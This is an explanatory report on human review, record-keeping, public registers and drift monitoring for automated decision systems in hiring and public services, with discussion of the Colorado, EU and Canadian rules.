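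The requirement to consider primary evidence matters most to the applicant. If the tool has misread a date and recorded that a job ended in 2021, a reviewer who checks only that record will agree with the ranking, while one who opens the résumé will see the mistake in seconds. Training helps if it covers the tool's known failures, such as misread dates. A junior recruiter who finds the error also needs the authority to reopen the shortlist.

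According to Ogletree Deakins, the August draft added that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The adopted rules, according to Staney, bar AI from assisting in the review, so an employer cannot use a second model to confirm the first. They also require the employer to acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish within 45. The August draft set the same deadlines, and the American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) noted that they matched those in California's privacy law.

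Even so, the review may come too late. If the employer sends its account on day 30, takes 15 days to answer her questions and then 45 to review the decision, she gets the result on day 90, when somebody else will probably have the job. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, deployers would suspend the adverse outcome during a review when possible under the August draft. That would help a family about to lose a benefit more than an applicant for a single vacancy.

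The employer can also refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable". If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 180 rejected applicants would take 60 hours, but if only one in ten asked, it would take six. The August draft presumed that review was reasonable when a denial of basic human needs was severe and irreversible, but a missed interview would rarely meet that test. An employer that placed a low value on each application could argue that even six hours was too much.

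Reviewers also need a specific objection to answer. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, calls for decision-specific reasons and for records of what the reviewer considered. An applicant who isn't given reasons can write only that she disagrees. The records are needed to tell later whether the reviewer read the case carefully or just clicked a button.

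### Whether reviewers correct the system or follow it

Recent experiments give little evidence that human reviewers catch biased tools. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with automated recommendations. Participants advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow its recommendations as those advised by one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

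In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, using résumés of controlled quality and recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even when they thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

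Both experiments used fictional candidates, so no real jobs were at stake. Participants in the second were recruited online and did not answer to an employer. Neither study tested an appeal, where the reviewer starts with a complaint and a reason to suspect an error. The studies are therefore better evidence about the recruiter who first sees a ranking than about the person who reviews it later.

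Reviewers did better at a real child-protection hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made a screening tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against details from the call and case records, whereas participants in the hiring experiments had much less information to check the recommendation against.

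In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Their *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* suggests that the problem may be that people defer to any confident recommendation. If so, replacing the tool with a senior colleague's opinion would not help the reviewer think independently.

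*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination improved on both when people were better at the task than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human review should therefore help most where the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as the original document or what the applicant said in a phone call.

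Having reviewers form their own judgment before they see a system's recommendation can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made 199 people think before accepting AI advice, for instance by deciding before they saw it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, though participants liked them least. A hiring reviewer could likewise read the résumé and record a view before seeing the ranking. This would take longer, and an employer that bought the tool to save time has little reason to do it voluntarily.

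### Blame, and measuring the reviewers

Human review can also protect the organisation by shifting blame to the employee. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can be blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Suppose a manager gives a recruiter 100 minutes to review 200 rankings. If the recruiter approves a discriminatory list, the employer can say that a human made the decision, although the manager set the pace and the vendor built the ranking.

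In an extreme case from health insurance, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor approved every refusal, but no reviewer could have examined a medical file in that time, however well trained or senior.

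In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight and argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. This would place the duty on the institution that designs the job rather than the employee who does it.

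Reversal rates, the obvious measure of human review, are easy to misread. Suppose an employer's tool rejects 1,000 people, 40 ask for review, and reviewers reverse 30 of those decisions. The 75% reversal rate shows that reviewers are willing to overrule the tool, but it also suggests that some of the 960 people who never asked were wrongly rejected. A rate of 2% could mean that the tool is accurate or that reviewers approve its decisions with little scrutiny.

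Many errors can go unseen when few people appeal. The health policy organisation KFF (2025) studied American Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run health plans for older and disabled people. It found that in 2023 people appealed only 11.7% of the plans' refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that the plans fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the refusals appealed. These figures cover all refusals, not only automated ones, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, an insurer that counted only successful appeals would miss any errors in the 88.3% of refusals that were not appealed.

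An employer can learn more by having a second person review a random sample of rejections that nobody challenged. It can also test its reviewers by mixing in files with known errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted wrong rejections, they have missed 60% of them. The planted files should use fictional applicants so that no real person waits on the result. The employer should report the time spent per file alongside these figures, because a low catch rate at 30 seconds a file is a reason to change the workload before blaming the reviewer.

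Colorado's adopted rules take a small step in this direction. Staney reports that an employer's evidence for rebutting the presumption of influence can include decisions that went against the tool's output. Disagreement alone is weak evidence, since a manager could ask recruiters to overrule a few unimportant rankings each month. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, because the employer knows which rankings are wrong and the recruiters do not.

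## Records and public registers

An employer can report how long its reviewers spent on each file, or how many planted errors they caught, only if somebody recorded it at the time. Similarly, a court, regulator or rejected applicant who asks about a disputed decision months later has to work from whatever records the employer kept.

### Reconstructing one decision

The applicant whose job dates the tool misread ranked 64th of 200, and nobody opened her file. A useful record of her rejection might look like this:

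| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2, with the employer's settings of 1 March 2027 | Which software to rerun, and whether a past audit covered it |
| Inputs | Her résumé as she sent it, and the data the tool extracted, including "last job ended 2021" | Whether she or the tool made the mistake |
| Output | Score 58 out of 100, rank 64 of 200 | Whether the tool or a person put her out of the running |
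| Threshold | Top 20 go to the recruiter; the hiring manager chose this on 2 March | How close she came, and who chose the cut-off |
| Human action | None before the rejection on 9 March | Whether anyone read her application |
| Reason given | "Lack of recent experience", sent on 12 March | Whether the stated reason matches what lowered her score |

The record has to contain both the applicant's résumé and the data the tool took from it, because a reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing them. Her rank also depended on the other 199 applicants' scores, so a reviewer needs those to confirm that the right dates would have put her 14th. The employer can keep those scores without names.

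Cobbe and colleagues stress that records should capture what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from written procedure. An employer's manual might tell recruiters to review a sample of applications that score below the cut-off, but only a log can show whether anyone opened a particular applicant's file.

Logs alone are not enough for accountability. A perfect log of Robodebt would have shown the averaged income in every file, but not the legal advice officials received before launch. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, such as logs of its operation, from records about it, such as test data, risk assessments and staff manuals.

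### What developers hand over, and how long records last

An employer that rents a hiring tool cannot write most of the records about it. Colorado's law and the EU's AI Act both require the tool's developer to supply some of those records.

| | Colorado SB 26-189 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the deployer receives | Intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for use, monitoring and human review | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and how to read the logs |
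| What the developer keeps | Version identifiers, changelogs, documentation and notices of material updates | Full technical documentation, including design choices, training data and test results |
| Logs of the system in operation | No express requirement | The system must record events automatically |
| How long | Developer: three years after creating the record. Deployer: three years after the decision | Documentation: ten years after the system goes on the market. Logs: at least six months |
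| From | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |

The European documentation is fuller and is kept longer, but the logs may not be kept as long. An applicant who first suspects discrimination a year after her rejection could find a thorough account of how the developer built the tool but no record of her own score. The Act also does not specify what a hiring tool's log must contain, beyond events that help identify risks and monitor the system.

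Colorado's three-year retention periods for developers and deployers start at different times. Suppose a developer writes the documentation for version 4.2 in January 2027, an employer uses that version to reject someone in June 2029, and the developer then withdraws it. The employer must keep its records until June 2032, but the developer may delete the documentation in January 2030. If it does, an investigator in 2031 would have to rely on the employer having saved its copy. The wording of the two duties also differs, since a developer's records include version identifiers and changelogs, while a deployer's "may include" them, as applicable.

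When a developer's documents are incomplete, some of the deployer's duties narrow. As the previous section explained, an employer has to name the tool's version and data sources only as far as the developer has supplied them, so the applicant gets less information. Other duties still apply in full, such as the requirement that the human reviewer know the principal factors behind the tool's output. If the vendor treats those factors as a trade secret, it must tell the employer that it has withheld something, but the employer still lacks the information its reviewer needs.

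Delayed notice of updates can also leave a gap in the records. Colorado requires developers to report material updates "within a reasonable time". If a vendor changes its hosted tool on Monday and tells the employer on Friday, decisions made in between may be recorded under the wrong version number. The vendor can prevent this by having the tool include its version number in every output. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that buyers secure the means to audit suppliers or compel information from them, and an employer has the most power to insist on this before signing the contract.

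### How record-keeping changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues argue that organisations change their work so they can record it, and that employees then adapt to the records. They call this "accountability capture", after the researcher Philip Agre's 1993 account of how employers reorganise work so that computers can track it. In one of their examples, employers began counting how often staff swiped their entry cards at the office, and some people responded by swiping in, having a coffee and going home. Amazon then set a minimum visit of two hours.

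Records of human review could become misleading in the same way. If an employer treats five minutes per file as evidence of a proper review, a recruiter can leave each file open for five minutes while doing something else, which would improve the log without making the review more careful.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited online in 21 countries. Eighty-seven reported that their organisations automatically recorded information about their systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. One described colleagues who "became more serious" about documentation. But 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One respondent had seen people make mass changes to data to meet performance targets, then reverse them after the audit.

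The records also gave managers a new way to watch their staff. Forty-seven respondents reported uses that included monitoring or improving employees' performance, and some described colleagues as depressed or less focused as a result. Only 18 were concerned that their organisation might use the data for other purposes.

The survey shows that evasion happens, but not how common it is or how much it misleads overseers. The respondents reported on their own workplaces, and most had five years' experience or less. Their systems included purchasing and logistics software as well as software that decides about people. Only 31 gave legal or regulatory compliance as a reason for keeping records, while 74 cited monitoring or improving the system, so the findings mostly concern records that organisations keep for themselves. People may behave differently when a regulator will read the file. Still,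 a log that adds a new entry for every change and never overwrites the old one is a simple remedy for the fake corrections.

### Canada's federal register

Some governments now publish registers of the kind AlgorithmWatch proposed, so that outsiders know which systems to ask about. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal bodies. They counted the answers in fields such as status, developer and main users, and hand-coded the descriptions for what departments wrote about the technology, the administrative process around it and staff judgement.

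About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in use. Departments had built 43.3% themselves and bought 38.1% from vendors, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. Of all the systems, 21.4% used personal information, and 24.4% of entries did not specify their data practices. Government employees were the intended users of 86.3%.

That last figure is a poor guide to who is affected. Officers at Canada's border agency use a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and travellers bear the consequences. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review or interpret the flags.

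They also found that departments described what their tools could do and how much time the tools would save, but rarely how they trained staff, what errors they expected or what an employee should do when the tool was wrong. None of the fields Das and colleagues list is specifically for human review, training or error rates, so a department can complete the form without mentioning them.

The study covers the register's text, not the systems, so a missing description of training does not mean that staff had none. The coding involved judgement, and the researchers did not measure how closely coders agreed. They also read the small number of completed impact assessments in the register as a sign of a gap between the government's rules and its practice. That may be right for some systems, but many entries are for translation, search or drafting tools that make no decisions about anyone, and the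 directive does not require assessments for those.

Their most troubling example is a system they could not find in the register. The immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, but no entry has that name. The department has described Chinook as a spreadsheet tool that uses no AI, which may explain its absence. If so, the register's scope is too narrow, because an applicant refused a visa has the same interest in knowing about the software whether or not it counts as AI.

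### New York's lists and Britain's records

A 2021 New York City law requires agencies to report every year on tools that use machine learning or similar analysis, help make decisions, and materially affect people's rights, benefits, safety or access to services. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. The increase may reflect more tools, better reporting or both. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools, including the Housing Authority and the Department of Probation.

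Some entries are informative. The children's services agency can give an extra quality check to only about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 child-protection investigations a year, so it uses a model to choose them. Its entry describes the training data and the outcome the model predicts, and confirms that investigators never see the scores. It gives the size of the test sample, 205,241 past observations, but not the results, so a reader cannot tell how often the model misses a child in danger.

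Parents also cannot learn from the list whether the model scored their child. A city official said at a council hearing that informing individuals depends on each agency's policies (citymeetings.nyc, *Discussion on mechanisms for informing the public about AI/ADS decisions*, 2024).

The larger weakness is that agencies report on themselves. They certify their own submissions, and the technology office had no way to verify all of them independently, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli raised the same problem on 27 August 2026, in a follow-up to his office's 2023 audit of the city's AI governance. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the city "still does not maintain a complete inventory" of its AI tools. Risk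 assessments were also partly voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations and had not finished procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, meant to evaluate the risks of city tools and handle complaints, was due by June. By the time of the follow-up, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced no further plans.

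New York State has had similar trouble with its first inventory. Only 13 of its roughly 100 agencies reported uses of AI that could directly affect the public, and New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that several high-profile programs were missing.

Journalists could spot those omissions because they already knew about the programs. An auditor could search more systematically by comparing a register with government contracts and payments. This would catch software that agencies buy but miss much of what they build themselves, such as the child-protection model, which has no vendor. The auditor would have to find those tools by starting from the decisions an agency makes and asking what software its staff use for each one.

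Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has some of the fields that Canada's register lacks. Its template covers the tool's purpose and data, human review, staff training and how people can appeal. Government policy requires central departments to publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. But publication started slowly, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

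### What to publish and what to reserve for regulators

Companies have some good reasons to keep records private. Respondents to the accountability-capture survey feared that leaked records would help competitors, and a developer that published its source code could lose years of work. But the New York entry on child protection describes a model's purpose, data and place in the process without revealing code. Secrecy is harder to defend when software calculates a legal entitlement, and a government should not buy a benefits formula that it is not allowed to explain. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which someone could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy because the system was an outside company's intellectual property.

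Security can justify withholding details that would help people evade a system. If Canada's border agency published the exact patterns that trigger a flag, smugglers would avoid them. That risk does not justify withholding information about how officers check a flag or how a wrongly flagged traveller can complain.

Privacy rules out publishing case records such as the rejected applicant's and is also a reason to delete them eventually, but deletion can destroy evidence. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British court case over police facial recognition, in which the police had deleted the images of people the system did not match. This protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. An organisation could instead keep a small random sample for testing, with strict limits on who may open it.

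These objections mostly concern particular details, so different readers can have different levels of access. The public needs to know that a system exists, what it decides, who is responsible for it, what staff do with its output, how it performed in tests and where to complain. A person affected by a decision needs the record of their own case. Only a regulator or court needs the complete logs, the code and whatever the developer considers secret. The AI Act divides access in a similar way for its planned EU database. Most entries will be public, but only authorities will be able to see those on police, migration and border systems.

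Giving only regulators access to the records would avoid most of the objections to public registers, but oversight would then depend on officials asking the right questions and getting honest answers. The ombudsman who investigated Robodebt could demand documents and still received a false explanation. A public register entry gives journalists, researchers and affected people a chance to notice what the regulator has missed.

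According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado's repealed law would have required developers to maintain a public inventory of use cases and report known discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. The new law instead requires documentation for deployers and records that are available to the attorney general on request.

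## Monitoring a system in use

Good records let an organisation reconstruct a single decision and compare thousands of them. The comparison is necessary because a system can pass every test before release and still fail a year later, even if nobody has changed its code. The applicants may be different, the outcomes it predicts may have new causes, staff may use the score in a new way, or the system's own decisions may have distorted the data it learns from.

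### Why an unchanged system can fail

A system's performance can change after release because the data it receives has changed, or because its inputs now relate differently to the correct outputs. Such changes are called drift, and the system's own decisions can cause them. Changes in how people use the system can do as much damage.

**New kinds of applicants.** A retail chain buys a hiring tool trained on people who applied to city shops, then opens shops in farming towns. Many applicants there have worked every harvest for years. The tool's training data included few such careers, and it treats the months between harvests as unemployment, so it gives reliable workers low scores. Similarly, in April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the program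 was raising spurious alerts.

The relation between a system's inputs and the outcomes it predicts can change while the system is in use. For example, a lender's model treats ten years with one employer as a sign of safety because only 4% of such borrowers used to default. Then the owner of a town's main factory announces that it will close. The workers' applications still look the same, but 15% of the workers with ten years at the factory now default, and the model still rates them as safe.

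Staff can change a system's outcomes by changing how they use it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of a company's jobs. The top 20 in a typical ranking are 11 men and 9 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.82. To save time, a manager tells recruiters to read only the top 10, who are 7 men and 3 women. The ratio falls to 0.43, although every score is the same.

**Feedback from the system's own decisions.** A benefits agency can inspect 300 claims a year, and 5% of claims contain errors in both its northern and southern districts. In the first year it happens to inspect 200 claims in the north and 100 in the south, and finds 10 errors in the north and 5 in the south. A model trained on the number of errors found rates the north as riskier, so the agency sends all 300 inspections there the next year. It then finds 15 errors in the north and none in the south, which seems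 to confirm the model's rating.

These changes become visible in different places and at different times:

| What has changed | Where it shows first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of people applying | Inputs, compared with the training data | Days or weeks |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | Error rates, once outcomes arrive | Months or years |
| How staff use the output | Logs of cut-offs, overrides and time per file | Days, if anyone keeps such logs |
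| Data shaped by earlier decisions | Cases picked at random instead of by the system | Only if the organisation runs such a sample |

A system's results can change considerably while it is in use. At the Barcelona employment service, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank by four-fifths between 2017 and 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or any deliberate intervention. The overall shortlisting rate halved to about 9% over the same period, perhaps because applications grew faster than vacancies. That fall alone would have halved the gap in percentage points. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of their rates rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the relative difference also narrowed, but the cause cannot be determined from the data.

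### A monitoring plan

Suppose the retail chain uses its tool to decide who gets an interview. Each month about 600 members of group A and 200 members of group B apply. The tool selects 40% of group A and 34% of group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.85.

The chain first chooses what to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society. A company's engineers probably watch availability already, but a hiring tool can run without interruption while it rejects the wrong people. The chain therefore also needs to track incoming applications, each group's selection rate, how often recruiters overrule the tool,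 and how new hires perform.

The chain then needs a baseline, the normal level against which it will judge later months. Laboratory test results are a poor choice if the test applicants differed from the real ones. The first few months of use are better, but a shop that starts in November will treat the Christmas rush as normal. The baseline should also stay fixed. If group B's rate fell by half a percentage point every month, after a year the rate would be 28% and the ratio 0.70, but a chain that compared each month only with the one before would probably never notice. A fixed baseline still detects only change, so the chain also needs an absolute limit in case the ratio was unacceptable from the start.

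The chain should set its alarm thresholds before seeing any results, because a manager who has just received a bad figure can find a reason to call it normal. Each threshold needs a named person and an action. A ratio below 0.80 for three months in a row might start an investigation, while a ratio below 0.60 might suspend the tool at once. Participants at the NIST workshops were still asking how to set baselines and thresholds.

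The next step in the chain is to collect outcomes, which for a hiring tool means finding out who did well in the job and who should have had an interview. Complaints are a poor substitute for this information. One workshop participant warned that people ignore automatic requests for feedback or answer only when they are unhappy, and a rejected applicant may not know there is anything to complain about.

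When an alarm goes off, the chain starts with the explanations that are easiest to check. It checks whether the data are complete, then whether the fall affects every shop and type of job, then whether recruiters have changed the cut-off, and only then the model. Suppose the fall occurs only at shops that adopted a new application form in May. The form drops foreign qualifications, which members of group B are more likely to have. The model is not at fault, and retraining it would have hidden the problem with the form.

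The chain can now repair the form, but it also has to reconsider the people it has already rejected. It should rerun the tool on everyone who has applied through the form since May and contact those who should have had an interview. Robodebt's officials, by contrast, corrected only the debts of people who had won at the tribunal.

If the chain cannot find the cause, it may have to suspend the tool, which is realistic only if it has another way to process applications. Reviewing 800 applications a month at five minutes each takes about 67 hours. A company that dismissed its recruiters when it bought the tool will be reluctant to turn it off, so the plan should specify in advance who would review the applications.

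### Late outcomes and missing people

A lender might count a loan as bad if the borrower falls three payments behind within two years. If a local factory closes in January 2027, the lender will not have complete results for that month's loans until January 2029, and the model will have scored two more years of applicants by then. The lender can get an earlier warning by watching for missed payments in the first three months, but some borrowers who miss an early payment recover, and others fall behind only in the second year. Research reviewed by Rao and colleagues describes true outcomes as often late, costly or unavailable.

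When a system rejects people, its operator cannot observe what would have happened if it had accepted them. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants a month and accepts 700, of whom 35 (5%) default. The default rate is 5% whether 100 or 200 of the refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender raises its cut-off, the default rate will probably fall and the model will look better, even though the lender is turning away more people who would have repaid.

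One remedy is to accept a few rejected applicants at random. If the lender made loans of €1,000 to one in 50 of the applicants it would have refused, it would make 72 such loans a year. If 18 of those borrowers defaulted and repaid nothing, the lender would lose €18,000 in principal, less the interest from the other 54. It could then estimate that 25% of refused applicants default, give or take ten percentage points. This estimate is rough for the money, but it would show whether the model was refusing mostly good borrowers. Credit records of refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere cost less, but those applicants are not typical, because another lender chose them.

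An employer can do the same by interviewing a few applicants below the cut-off. A benefits agency could pay some doubtful claims at random and check them later. It would also learn something from refusing sound claims at random, but no agency could justify taking away someone's income for an experiment.

Barcelona's employment service could not have drawn such a sample. Galdón-Clavell reports that nobody recorded which candidates the search platform left out, and that employers did not systematically report what happened to the people on their shortlists.

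#### Group membership

Missing answers about group membership make monitoring harder, just as they do bias audits. Many employers in Europe never ask about ethnicity or health, because the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, relaxed this restriction. A new Article 4a lets deployers as well as developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when that is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The article is already in force, unlike the high-risk duties.

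The conditions make long-term monitoring awkward. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It cannot give other parties access, so the retail chain could not send applicants' ethnicity to the tool's developer or, on a strict reading, show the records to an outside auditor. The article also explicitly does not oblige deployers to look for bias, so a company can avoid finding out by not asking applicants their ethnicity.

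#### Half the data each

The developer and the deployer usually hold different parts of the evidence:

| The developer knows | The deployer knows |
|---|---|
| What data it trained the model on | Who applied, and sometimes their group |
| Which version is running | Which cut-off recruiters use |
| How the model did in tests | When recruiters overruled it |
| How scores have moved across all its customers | Whom it hired and how they turned out |

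The developer might see that scores had fallen at 40 customers but not know whether any good applicants had missed out on a job. The retail chain might see that it was hiring fewer members of group B but not know whether the model, the form or the labour market was the cause. Participants at the NIST workshops called this "information asymmetry in monitoring". Privacy law and promises to business customers can stop a developer from sharing activity logs.

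The chain could solve much of this problem by sending the developer monthly counts of how many members of each group the tool selected and rejected at each shop. As long as the groups are large enough that no one is identifiable, the developer does not need the personal records. The chain can also keep these counts after it deletes the individual files. Its contract with the developer should provide for exchanging the counts.

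### How many decisions it takes to notice

Even with complete data, a real change can take a long time to distinguish from chance. Suppose group A's selection rate stays at 40% while group B's falls from 34% to 30%. Group B's impact ratio drops from 0.85 to 0.75. The number of decisions about group B that the chain needs, both before and after the fall, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

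Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so that if nothing had changed the test would still report a change one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. With the chain's figures:

n = 7.84 × (0.2244 + 0.2100) / 0.0016 ≈ 2,130

At 200 decisions a month, each period takes more than ten months. During the second period, the chain would reject about 85 members of group B whom it would have selected at the old rate. The formula covers only group B. Showing that the gap between the groups has widened takes even more data, because group A's rate also varies by chance.

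The size of the fall makes a great difference, as does the quality of the baseline:

| Situation | Decisions needed after the fall | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Group B falls from 34% to 30% | 2,130 | Over 10 months |
| The same, but 24% of applicants do not state their group | 2,130 with a known group | 14 months |
| The same, but years of data have fixed the old rate at 34% | 1,080 | Over 5 months |
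| Group B falls from 34% to 20% | 154 | About 3 weeks |

Monitoring is therefore good at catching sudden, severe failures but slow to catch moderate ones. Annual checks also make a mid-year change look smaller, because they average it with the months before. If group B's rate fell to 30% halfway through the year, the average for the year would be 32%. With 2,400 decisions a year, a comparison with the previous year would detect that difference less than a third of the time.

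#### Pooling

A developer can combine data from several customers. Five employers like the retail chain would together make 1,000 decisions about group B each month, so they would reach 2,130 in just over two months. Combining data works well if the cause is in the shared model, because the rate then falls for every customer.

Pooling makes a problem at a single employer harder to find. If only one of the five employers' rates drops to 30%, the combined rate falls to 33.2%, and detecting such a small change would take about 54,700 decisions, or four and a half years. The developer should test the pooled data for faults in the model and test each employer separately for faults in how that employer uses it. It should also compare each employer with its own past, because otherwise a change in the mix of employers could look like a change in the tool, by the same arithmetic that reverses results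 in pooled bias audits.

#### False alarms

The chain will not want to wait ten months before looking at its figures. But if it checks every month and reacts whenever the ratio is below 0.80, it will often react to nothing. Even if group B's true rate stayed at 34%, chance would push the ratio below 0.80 in about a quarter of months. Requiring several bad months in a row reduces false alarms at the price of delay:

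| Alarm rule | Average wait for a false alarm if nothing changes | Average time to detect a fall to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One month below 0.80 | 4 months | 1.4 months |
| Two months in a row | 20 months | 3.4 months |
| Three months in a row | Nearly 7 years | 6.2 months |

These figures assume 200 decisions about group B each month and a rate for group A that stays at exactly 40%. Three bad months in a row would be a sensible trigger for this chain, because it would catch the fall in about six months on average and would rarely raise a false alarm.

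Counting bad months is a crude form of sequential testing, which accounts for repeated looks at the data. More refined versions update a running total of the evidence after each decision and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. An ordinary test does not account for repeated looks, so applying one at the 5% level ten times as the data accumulate gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing many groups also increases the number of false alarms. A company that tests ten groups every month at the 5% level should expect about six a year.

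The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the company responds to an alarm. If an analyst first spends an hour checking the data, one false alarm every few months is acceptable. If the response is to suspend the tool, the company needs stronger evidence. However, no test is necessary once somebody has found a definite fault. If a recruiter notices in the first week that the new form drops foreign qualifications, the chain should fix it that day instead of waiting for 2,130 decisions.

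### What EU and Canadian law require

The AI Act divides monitoring between the developer and the deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current articles.

Article 72 requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the developer must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk and follow a plan that the developer writes as part of the technical documentation. A developer that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

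Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and, where relevant, inform the developer of what it finds. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty would cover the retail chain's faulty form. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents separately. Financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

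The duty to suspend is unusually strong, but Article 26 sets no measure or threshold for it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a fall in the ratio from 0.85 to 0.75 counts as a risk to fundamental rights. The developer's instructions have to describe the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If they don't mention selection rates, a deployer can follow them without calculating any.

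Galdón-Clavell points to another weakness in Article 72, which puts the main duty on the developer although much of the evidence about hiring outcomes comes from the deployer's operations. The article mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform developers only "where relevant". A developer whose customers send no data could still write a thorough plan but would have little to analyse.

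The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for the statistical comparison. The chain needed more than ten months of decisions on each side of the change. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months and keeps no monthly totals could not make the comparison.

The European Union's 2026 amendments replaced the binding template for monitoring plans, which the Commission was due to issue by February 2026, with guidance and a voluntary template, so that developers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. A fixed template would have made plans easier to compare, just as fixed figures made New York's audits easier to compare, but one form could hardly suit both a hiring tool and a medical device.

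The starting date of Article 72 is open to argument. The amendments postponed the chapter containing Article 26, but not the one with Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology laws, lists Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to developers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. That may be formally correct, but the rules that define those systems as high-risk and set the requirements to monitor do not apply until August 2028, so developers do not yet have applicable requirements to measure their products against.

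High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin may be exempt for much longer, because the duties don't apply to them until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 without any duty under the Act to monitor it. This gap is serious because a tool can drift without any change to its design, and an older tool has had more time to drift.

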